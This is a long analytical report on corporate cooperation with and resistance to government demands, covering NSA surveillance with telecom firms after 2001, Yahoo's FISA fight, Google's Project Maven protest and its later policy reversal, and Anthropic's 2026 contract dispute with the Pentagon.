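On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without the FISA court approval normally required. The authorisation lasted 30 days, and he kept renewing it until early 2007. It covered the contents of phone calls and emails where the NSA had good reason to think that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in terrorism. The NSA limited this to communications with at least one end abroad. Up to January 2007 it targeted about 37,700 phone numbers and email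 addresses for content collection, 92 per cent of them foreign.

The president also let the NSA collect metadata in bulk. Analysts started from a suspect's number, listed every number it had been in contact with, and then listed the contacts of those numbers. This method works best if the analyst already has everybody's records. Companies A and B therefore sent the NSA records of all calls on their long-distance and international networks, hourly or daily, and almost all the customers in those records had nothing to do with terrorism.

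The NSA needed the help of private companies because they owned the small number of switches that most international calls passed through. Company A could give it access to 39 per cent of calls into and out of the United States, Company B to 28 per cent and Company C to 14 per cent, or 81 per cent in all.

Officials thought the FISA court was too slow. Ordinary applications took four to six weeks, by the NSA's account, and even emergency ones took a day or more, while officials expected another attack and suspects kept changing their numbers. Later events partly supported this concern. When the NSA began collecting the contents of communications under court orders in January 2007, the number of foreign targets it was following fell from 11,000 to 3,000. But officials could have asked Congress to change the law. The inspector general could not establish why they had dropped early efforts to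 do so, though anecdotal evidence suggested they feared a public debate would reveal their methods.

Between the attacks and the president's order, Companies A and B contacted the NSA without being asked and offered to help. Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calling records and offered the records to the NSA. The NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested that the company try the FBI.

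On 8 October the NSA told the staff who dealt with Companies A, B and C to ask for their cooperation. The NSA made clear that taking part was voluntary, and all three agreed within a few working days. Formal letters followed on 16 October. According to the draft, however, A and B were already providing the contents of calls on 6 October, two days before anyone at the NSA had instructions to ask. The draft is unfinished and may have a date wrong, but if the dates are right, A and B began helping on trust.

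### Letters instead of court orders

The NSA sent 147 letters between October 2001 and December 2006, usually a new one each time the president renewed the programme. In the first, the NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, asked for help collecting international traffic, along with call records and internet data. He wrote that the president had authorised the request under his constitutional powers and that the Attorney General agreed it was lawful.

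The companies had no way to check the legal reasoning behind the programme. One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, had written the first legal opinions, and the White House would not let even the NSA's lawyers read them. The NSA's inspector general found it "strange" that the agency was carrying out a legally doubtful programme without being told the legal theory. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, also needed White House permission before he could tell a company's outside lawyers about the programme.

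Company C was worried about being sued, so in June 2003 its chief lawyer asked the Attorney General for a written opinion and an order to comply. Two months later the company received a letter that called the government's request lawful and directed it to help. The letter came from the same administration that wanted the help, and no judge had considered whether the request was lawful.

The assurances weakened in March 2004. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that FISA prohibited the bulk collection of internet metadata, and the Attorney General did not sign the next renewal. The letters of 12 March cited the approval of the president's counsel instead. Anyone at a company who compared them with earlier letters could have seen that the Attorney General no longer vouched for the programme, but the inspector general recorded no company that withdrew because of the change. The president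 stopped the metadata collection a week after the letters, and in July the FISA court let it resume under an order.

Congress later had the inspectors general of five agencies review the program, including the companies' part in it. The PSP IG Group's *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* contains some of their results. The Justice Department's inspector general judged that Yoo's analysis was at least factually flawed, and that it had been inappropriate to leave the first assessment to one lawyer. According to the summary in the ACLU's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2015), the classified version, released that year, concluded that FISA had not permitted the domestic phone records collection that Bush authorised.

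### Who declined

| Company | When the NSA asked | What it did | Concern on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | October 2001 | Agreed; gave calls, emails, call records and internet metadata | None |
| B | October 2001 | Agreed; gave the same kinds of data | None |
| C | October 2001 | Agreed; gave calls from the start and most other data later | Liability, raised in 2003 |
| D, an internet provider | September 2002 | Gave a small amount of email for part of 2003 | None |
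| E | Early 2002 | Chief executive agreed; general counsel later declined | Not stated |
| F, an internet provider | October 2002 | Asked for a letter from the Attorney General; did not take part | Liability |
| G | April 2003 | Wanted advice from outside lawyers; the NSA dropped the request | Not stated |

Companies A, B and C already worked with the NSA and had officials with security clearances who dealt with it as part of their jobs. The NSA approached these officials, and all three companies agreed within days. At F and G, the NSA's first recorded meeting included company lawyers, and neither company took part. At E, the chief executive said yes but a lawyer said no. Seven companies are too few to prove much, but companies seem to have found it easier to refuse when the request reached a lawyer who had no standing relationship with the agency.

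Company G wanted independent legal advice, and the NSA decided that the risk of telling another lawyer about the secret program outweighed the value of G's help. G never formally refused, but a company that knew the NSA would react this way could have asked for outside advice as a polite way to decline.

The inspector general recorded no penalty for companies D, E, F or G, and wrote that the NSA understood if a company saw the programme as too great a liability. But this is the agency's own account, and the former head of one telephone company gave a very different one.

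### Qwest and the claim of retaliation

Joseph Nacchio ran Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, from 1997 to 2002. His lawyer, Herbert Stern, said in 2006 that the government had asked in 2001 for access to Qwest customers' phone records without a warrant or the FISA court's approval. He said that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had complied, but that Qwest had refused because it thought the request broke privacy law (CBS News, *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?*).

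In court papers unsealed in October 2007, Nacchio also claimed that the NSA had approached Qwest more than six months before the September 11 attacks about a programme that the company's top lawyer considered illegal. He said the government withdrew a $200 million contract after Qwest declined. The Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* reports that the court had blacked out the details of the programme.

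Some reporters merged the two requests. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) reports that the NSA asked for customers' calling records at a meeting on 27 February 2001. A news report quoted by Harper's (2007) separates the requests and dates the one for call records to late 2001, after the attacks. Because the details are blacked out, the papers do not establish that the NSA wanted Americans' phone records before September 2001.

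The evidence that the NSA retaliated against Qwest is thin. The blog Emptywheel (2007) reviewed the filings and found no dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's general counsel judged illegal. It was unclear whether Qwest lost Groundbreaker, a large NSA outsourcing contract, for that reason. The agency gave the work to other companies in July 2001, but companies often lose bids for ordinary reasons. *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (Henson, 2007) describes a government filing, unsealed later in 2007, that contradicted Nacchio's account.

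Nacchio made the claim while fighting a conviction for insider trading. Between 26 April and 15 May 2001 he sold about 1.26 million Qwest shares at $37 to $42 each. His staff had been warning him that the company depended on one-off sales of network capacity and that buyers were running out. In September he cut the revenue forecast by a billion dollars, and by then the shares had lost more than half their value since January. In 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts covering his sales in April and May and acquitted him on the counts for January to March. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $19 million and ordered him to forfeit more than $52 million, according to the first appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio* (McConnell 2008).

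Nacchio wanted to tell the jury that he had expected secret government contracts and was therefore optimistic about Qwest when he sold his shares. The trial judge kept the classified information out. The appeal judges upheld that ruling but ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness. In a passage quoted by Wash Park Prophet (2008), a Colorado law blog, they reasoned that having secret good news does not excuse an insider who trades on secret bad news, and that an insider who holds information he cannot disclose must not trade. The full Tenth Circuit restored the conviction in *US v. Nacchio* (2009).

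No court ever decided whether the NSA had punished Qwest. The claim would not have cleared Nacchio even if true, and his trial was a poor place to test it.

The NSA draft gives another reason for caution about his story. Company E, which the draft does not name, may well be Qwest, because the NSA asked it for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, where Qwest was the main local telephone company. If E was Qwest, Nacchio himself was the chief executive who agreed to cooperate on 11 February 2002, and a lawyer stopped the arrangement later. Stern, by contrast, said that Nacchio had ordered his staff to refuse.

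### Exposure, Mark Klein and the lawsuits

On 16 December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants. It had held the story for about a year at the government's request. President Bush confirmed the interception the next day but did not mention call records. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had supplied call records to the NSA and that Qwest had refused.

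Verizon and BellSouth denied giving the NSA bulk records, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that either had a contract to do so. The NSA draft gives some support to the denial by BellSouth, which was mainly a local company. According to the draft, the agency did not approach local telephone companies, because their traffic was mostly domestic.

The best public evidence about a particular company came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. In January 2006 he took internal documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They showed that in 2003 AT&T had fitted splitters to fibre-optic cables at its building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. The splitters divided the light in each cable into two identical signals. One continued to its destination, so customers noticed nothing, and the other went to a locked room, 641A, which held equipment for analysing internet traffic.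 Klein said that only a technician cleared by the NSA could work there.

Klein could show that AT&T copied the traffic, but not what the NSA kept. His account fits the inspector general's description of how the NSA collected emails, by sending instructions directly to equipment on the companies' premises.

The foundation had sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers a few weeks after the *New York Times* report, in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The government intervened and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a trial would reveal state secrets. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused. He held that the government and AT&T had already said enough in public that their general relationship was not a secret, and that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged dragnet was legal. AT&T and the government appealed.

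Congress settled the matter before the appeal court did, by passing the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed in July 2008. The act required courts to dismiss such a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written request describing the programme as authorised by the president and determined to be lawful. The NSA's letters fitted this description. The Attorney General could also certify that the company had given no help at all, and could keep secret which reason applied. The judge only had to find that substantial evidence supported the certificate.

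Supporters of legal immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith after a terrorist attack, relying on written assurances from the government. The companies also could not defend themselves properly, because the letters that might have cleared them were classified. Supporters also argued that if a company had to pay damages for helping in an emergency, the next company would hesitate to help.

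Opponents pointed out that the law already protected any company with a court order or a proper certification, and argued that companies holding one would not have needed a new law. Secrecy weakens this argument, since a company could not show the court a certification it was not allowed to discuss. But the inspector general's draft, which the public could not read in 2008, partly supports it. The only letters it quotes as using the earlier law's wording are those the Attorney General sent to companies A, B and C on 24 January 2006, more than four years after the programme began and five weeks after the newspaper exposed it.

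Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the immunity in December 2011. It held that Congress had not given the Attorney General too much power and had not denied the customers a fair process, partly because they could still sue the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012, and no court ever ruled on whether AT&T had broken the law. The customers' separate suit against the NSA also failed because the courts accepted that the evidence was a state secret.

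### Yahoo's challenge, and its later compliance

In August 2007 Congress passed a temporary forerunner of section 702. Yahoo refused to comply with directives under that law to hand over foreigners' communications. It argued before the FISA court that the surveillance was too broad and violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data*.

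The court rejected the argument in the spring of 2008. The government then threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day and, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*, proposed doubling the fine every week. Yahoo would have owed about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. It gave in and, as Feeney (2014) reported, began supplying data to PRISM, the NSA programme that collects communications from internet companies. Yahoo lost its appeal that August, although the appeal court accepted that it could argue for its customers' constitutional rights, which the customers could not do themselves because they did not know about the demands.

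After defeating Yahoo in court, the government got the court's permission to show papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo's fight may have made it harder for those companies to refuse, since they learned of the ruling from the government.

The public learned almost nothing until 2014, when the court released about 1,500 pages after Yahoo pressed for them. Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote that parts of the record were still classified and "unknown even to our team" (quoted in Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data*, 2014).

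Yahoo behaved differently in 2015. Reuters reported in October 2016 that the company had secretly built software to search all its customers' incoming email for particular characters, at US intelligence officials' demand. According to Reuters, Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and Bell, the lawyer who had publicised the earlier fight, had the email engineers write it without telling the security team. The team found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had planted it. The security chief, Alex Stamos, left in June 2015 and reportedly told his staff he had been left out of a decision that harmed users. Yahoo called the report misleading and said no such scanning existed on its systems. The *New York Times* reported that the FISA court had ordered the search and that Yahoo had adapted an existing filter.

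If the reports are right, Yahoo was compelled to help and could have contested the demand, as it had in 2007, but some executives reportedly expected to lose. Stamos could resign, but by then the software was already running. A company that limits such work to a few people leaves its other staff no chance to object in time, and an AI lab could do the same.

### The phone records after 2006

After the story broke in December 2005, one of the original companies told the NSA that it was uneasy about handing over call records on the president's authority alone and wanted a court order, according to the agency's general counsel. The Justice Department had advised in 2004 that this collection was lawful, and that advice had not changed, but the publicity was new. The FISA court signed an order on 24 May 2006, and the collection continued without interruption.

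The provider wanted protection for what it was already doing and had not asked to stop. The order gave the NSA essentially the same data, with somewhat tighter rules on access. Still, the episode suggests the companies had more bargaining power than they had used. Hayden's successor, General Keith Alexander, thought losing Companies A and B would irrevocably damage US signals intelligence. The companies might not have won a court order so easily in 2001, because the FISA court had not yet approved any bulk collection. By 2006 officials knew it would, since it had approved the bulk collection of internet metadata in 2004.

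After that, no recipient contested the telephone orders for almost eight years, although the statute gave them a way to do so. A FISA court judge noted the lack of challenges in August 2013, two months after Snowden's leaks. The first challenge came in January 2014, from a company that newspapers identified as Verizon. A federal judge in Washington had just found the programme probably unconstitutional, and the company asked the FISA court to cancel, change or reaffirm its order in light of that ruling. The court reaffirmed it in March. In May 2015, in a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, an appeals court in New York ruled that the statute had never authorised the bulk collection. Congress ended it the following month.

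### What made silence easy

Secrecy probably mattered most. In 1945 the executives feared that their own workers would expose them, and in 2005 exposure led a provider to ask for a court order even though its legal advice had not changed. While the help stayed secret, customers could not leave or sue over it, and the companies faced no consequences.

Assurances of legality made helping easier still, because managers could cite them to their own lawyers. These assurances rarely had much legal force. Forrestal's promise could not bind later administrations, and nobody at the companies could read Yoo's opinion. But after September 2001, a manager with a letter from the NSA's director citing the president and the Attorney General could reasonably feel that refusing was riskier than helping.

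The effect of the companies' dependence on the state is harder to measure. Telephone companies need licences and want government contracts. The NSA budgeted about $146 million for its programme between 2002 and 2006, including money for partnerships with companies. But nothing on record shows that anyone threatened Companies A, B or C, and two of them had offered help without being asked. Nacchio's story may have frightened other executives whether or not it was true.

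Immunity came too late to explain what the companies did in 2001, though the cable companies had sought something like it from the start. It matters more for how companies respond to later requests. The 2008 Act also protects any company that obeys a directive under section 702, a power that may reach AI companies too. A company that complies quietly therefore has little reason to fear lawsuits from its customers, while one that refuses can face fines, as Yahoo did.

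## Did staff protest end Google's part in Project Maven, and what did it change?

Yahoo's executives reportedly kept the 2015 email search from their own security team until the software was running. Google's managers were also quiet about the Project Maven contract they signed with the military in September 2017, but other staff learned of it while it still had about a year to run. Thousands of employees asked Google to cancel the contract. Google refused, but announced in June 2018 that it would not renew it.

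### What Google was building

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's first task was to automate some of the watching with machine learning, in which a program learns from many labelled examples to recognise similar things in new footage. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the first press report of Google's role, said the initial goal was to detect objects in as many as 38 categories. Maven could also track individuals' movements to and from different places. The military had reportedly been using it against Islamic State since December 2017.

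Google said that the software only flagged images for a person to review, was for "non-offensive uses only", and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. An analyst who has watched video for hours can miss a civilian as easily as a fighter, so better detection might well prevent some mistaken strikes. But it might also help the military carry out more strikes, and many of Google's staff did not want to help with either.

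Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven for the Pentagon, told a technology conference in the summer of 2017 that nobody sold a finished system of the kind the government needed, and that the government could build one only with commercial partners.

Google won its part after what one of its sales staff called a five-month race. It worked through ECS Federal, a government contractor, rather than under a direct contract with the Pentagon, and this kept Google's name out of public view. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports the terms as Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, summarised them that September. The deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months.

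Black also wrote that, as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but it could equally mean what the Pentagon planned to spend on Maven across all its suppliers.

Google stood to gain more from other Pentagon work than from Maven itself. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently meaning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. She also wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification that Google's cloud service needed for government work, which she called "priceless".

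Google told reporters that it was supplying TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data, but this account was incomplete. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would start testing its technology the following June. Google's engineers kept improving the product with the military, including the screens analysts would use, and were considering harder tasks that the military wanted done.

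### What the managers feared

The leaked emails also cover how to present the deal, for which Google had no press plan. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud division, warned that the contract was "red meat to the media". She did not know what would happen if reporters started writing that Google was secretly building AI weapons. She and Diane Greene, the division's head, had been promoting what they called humanistic AI, and Li wanted to be very careful to protect that image.

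Black disagreed about keeping the contract secret. It allowed press releases only if both sides consented, and the Pentagon had promised to say nothing about Google without the company's approval. But she expected the news to get out anyway, perhaps through a freedom of information request, so she suggested that Google release it on its own terms. Google announced nothing, and the story broke six months later.

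Nobody in the published emails asks whether Google should do the work at all. The emails are a small selection, and people may have raised that question elsewhere, but the managers on this thread were worried about Google's reputation. Publicity is more likely to sway a company when that is its main worry.

### From a quiet refusal to a public announcement

The resistance began early in 2018, when nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed this feature to win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Urs Hölzle, Google's most senior technical executive, then said the feature would be postponed, though another source said only that the engineers had reduced its scope.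 Colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine, and staff who spoke to Bloomberg thought their boycott had set off the larger protest.

Most staff outside the cloud division heard about Maven in late February, when somebody discussed it on an internal mailing list. Reporters had the story within about a week, in early March. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Greene defended the project and said it was worth "only" $9 million.

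By 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They opened with their belief that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*). They asked Google to cancel Maven and adopt a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

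Greene conceded part of this within days. At a meeting that month, she promised that Google would not take on more work like Maven until it had written ethical principles, and she apologized that Google had signed the Maven contract without any, according to Fortune (2018). Google also held debates with speakers for and against the project, but it did not cancel the contract.

In May about a dozen employees resigned in protest, according to Gizmodo (2018), which interviewed several of them. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) puts the number in the dozens. Those who resigned objected to AI in drone warfare and felt that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. The letter had nearly 4,000 signatures by then. More than 90 academics published their own open letter, which also called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons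 (Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*).

The leaked emails appeared on 31 May. The next morning Greene told cloud staff that Google would not seek another contract when the current one ended in March 2019. On 7 June Pichai published the company's AI principles, and on 8 June Greene admitted in an email to staff that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She said she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

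### How much of this was the protest's doing

Greene herself gave the backlash as the reason for not renewing the contract. According to people at the meeting, she called the backlash terrible for the company and said Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively (Gizmodo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018). This is a second-hand account of what an executive told unhappy staff, so it may overstate their influence. But it fits the other evidence. Greene had put government contracts at the centre of her strategy, the sales team expected Maven to grow, and nothing that has come out suggests Google planned to leave before its staff objected.

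The number of signatures cannot be the whole explanation, though. About 4,000 people signed, roughly 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff. In May, when almost all of them had signed and a dozen employees had left, Gizmodo still found little sign that management was changing its position.

Press coverage got worse in the last days of May, when reporters obtained emails showing that Greene had understated the contract. The Intercept's article came out the day before the announcement, so it can hardly have caused the decision alone, but Google's press office had already been answering questions about the emails. Press pressure is difficult to separate from staff pressure here, because someone inside Google presumably leaked the emails, and there would have been much less of a story without the protest.

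The contract was also cheap to give up. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $111 billion in 2017, so $15 million was a little over an hour's revenue. But Maven was supposed to lead to far larger contracts. Google gave up Maven and kept pursuing the larger contracts. Greene's announcement and Pichai's principles both left the company free to bid for JEDI.

Recruitment probably worried managers too. Few people could do advanced machine-learning research in 2018, and Google was competing with other companies to hire them. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, and the academics who signed the open letter taught the people Google hoped to hire. The evidence is indirect, since neither Greene nor Pichai is reported to have mentioned hiring.

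The executives' doubts seem to have been about procedure and image. Greene regretted signing the contract without principles in place, and in a Google post on 7 June she said the company had seen the need for them when it first considered the contract. She still defended the contract's purpose, writing that "saving lives was the overarching intent". Hölzle gave in to the nine engineers but did not, as far as anyone reported, question military work in general.

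The protest was very likely necessary to end Google's part in Maven, but it worked under easy conditions. The contract was tiny, and because it was about to expire, Google could leave without breaking it. Greene stressed in the same post that Google "honors its contracts". There is no public sign that the Pentagon tried to punish Google, as it would punish Anthropic in 2026. The nine engineers who refused to build the air gap may have had more power than the 4,000 signatories, because Google needed that work done. However, Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have found others to do it.

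### Maven without Google

Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said another technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, but not its AI services. Google's new ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Walker did not name the company or say what Google would be paid.

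Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, replaced Google. Amazon had also competed for Maven in 2017, and by Black's account its cloud service already ran some of the work. According to VentureBeat (2018), the Pentagon had added $100 million to the programme one month after the first press reports, and by the day of Greene's announcement it was planning to expand the programme further.

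Maven then grew well beyond drone video. Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, combines information from satellites, drones and other sensors and helps officers choose targets. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract for it worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit by $795 million, to almost $1.3 billion. If the Pentagon spends all of that, it will average about $255 million a year, close to the figure in Black's 2017 email. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts Palantir's Maven business at $13 billion without giving a source, which is probably a mistake because it is about ten times the contract's limit.

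Google's departure therefore did not stop the programme, and evidence that it slowed Maven is hard to find. Some delay is plausible, since a new supplier had to learn the work. But the software Google had used was free to download, as staff critics of the project knew at the time, and Google had 18 months to help the Pentagon learn to use it.

### The pledge, and how Google dropped it

The principles of June 2018 named four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

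- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance tools that break international norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with international law or human rights

Google's pledge was narrower than the ban on warfare technology that staff had asked for. Pichai wrote in the same Google post that work with the military would continue in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Kelleher called the pledge vague in his headline, and its wording might have allowed Maven itself. If the software only flagged images for human review, as Google had insisted for months, its principal purpose was arguably not to injure anyone. Yet Google said that it would not have bid for Maven had the principles existed, according to the NZ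 Herald. The effect of the rule therefore depended on who at Google was interpreting it.

Another clause said that, in deciding whether a use was acceptable, Google would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or building something specially for the customer. This makes some sense, since a company has more responsibility for a targeting system than for a spreadsheet. The clause also helps explain how Google's reviewers could later approve selling plain computing power to the next Maven contractor. In July 2019, some staff complained to The Intercept (2019) that Google was still helping to get AI to the Pentagon and the police, by giving financial and technological support instead of taking on controversial contracts directly.

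The pledge did limit Google's military work at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked certifications required for parts of the contract. The missing certifications would have been reason enough to withdraw, and the nine engineers may have contributed to that problem by delaying the air gap. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI. In December 2022 Google won a share of its replacement, a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

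In April 2024 Google's website still listed the four exclusions, but below them it said that the list "may evolve", a sentence that was not in Pichai's original post. In February 2025 Google removed the list. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had replaced the passage on weapons and surveillance with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

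Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, does not mention the deletion. It gives two reasons for the revision. First, AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and many governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks. Second, there was a global competition for leadership in AI. Google thought democracies should win it, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to "support national security".

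The second reason is serious. If a rival state is building military AI, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help may end up with worse weapons or worse safeguards. Elected governments also have a better claim than a company's managers to decide what national defence requires. But Google knew in 2018 that other countries were developing military AI, and Cukor had said publicly in 2017 that the United States was in an AI arms race. The clear changes by 2025 were that the Pentagon had become a much bigger customer for AI and that Google was selling to it again. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both condemned Google's policy change.

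Under the new principles, Google is still supposed to weigh benefits against risks case by case. It can turn down military work, but no one, including its staff, can now say in advance which work it will refuse. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform for all its personnel that ran on Google's AI model, Gemini.

### Whether the staff won anything

The protesters arguably won little, since Maven is bigger than ever, Google kept its military customers, and the pledge lasted less than seven years. The Next Web calls 2018 a real victory, but the last time Google's workforce constrained the company's defence ambitions.

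Google also became a harder place to organise in. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that the company responded by cracking down on internal communication and closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also said that layoffs have made tech workers easier to replace and less willing to take risks. In 2024 Google dismissed staff who had held sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. If all this is a consequence of the 2018 protest, that protest may have left later protesters with less power. But layoffs and cost-cutting spread across the whole industry, including companies that had no comparable protest, so the 2018 protest can explain only part of the change.

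Defenders of the protest can reply that the norm and the delay it produced were valuable even though they did not last. Beatrice Nolan writes that Google was wary of any defence project after Maven, and the company stayed out of the largest Pentagon cloud contract of the period. For more than six years Google, one of the world's leading AI companies, had a published rule against building weapons, which staff could cite in arguments with their managers and journalists could check. VentureBeat saw the outcome in 2018 as proof of what tech workers can do when they take a stand, and employees at other firms also protested against government contracts that year.

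The protest failed to keep AI out of drone warfare, because Palantir was willing to do the work, but for several years it largely succeeded in keeping Google's own researchers from having to build weapons. Most of the benefit would lie in what Google's pledge stopped it from building for the Pentagon between 2018 and 2025, and nobody can say what that was.

Managers who write a policy in response to a protest can rewrite it when the protest is over. Google's staff had no vote on the principles and no contract that enforced them. When Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", the employees who objected no longer had a company rule to cite.

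## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon in 2026?

Google left Project Maven without any known penalty. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms eight years later, the government cancelled its defence contracts, told every federal agency to stop using its products and tried to stop defence contractors from dealing with it at all. Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed.

### The contract and the two red lines

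American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, to spread AI through the department. A month later Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

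Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for its ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the rules by technical means. Claude Gov had a safeguard that scored users' prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the safeguard could not block replies.

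In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This kind of contract term, called an "any lawful use" clause, stops the supplier from setting limits beyond those in law. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put this clause in every contract for AI services, so every other lab that wanted Pentagon work faced the same term.

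Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, exchanged emails and draft wording from early December to early March. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If he was right about the law, a promise to follow it would have offered little protection against such surveillance. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

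The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic had banned. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reported that officials objected mainly to a private company dictating how AI could be used for national security while the government was racing China. They also worried that Anthropic might question a use of Claude at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied it would do.

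One episode probably made that worry worse. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive operation overseas. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Steptoe describes the evidence more strongly, as an assertion by Anthropic that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. But Amodei said in February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". These accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing what Anthropic told the Pentagon. A commander might have been alarmed by a question that seemed routine to the company, such as whether a use fell within the contract.

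### The deadline

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not suggest that its models were unsafe or insecure. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

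If Anthropic did not, he said, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

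Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Axios reported that Michael called him a "liar" with a "God complex".

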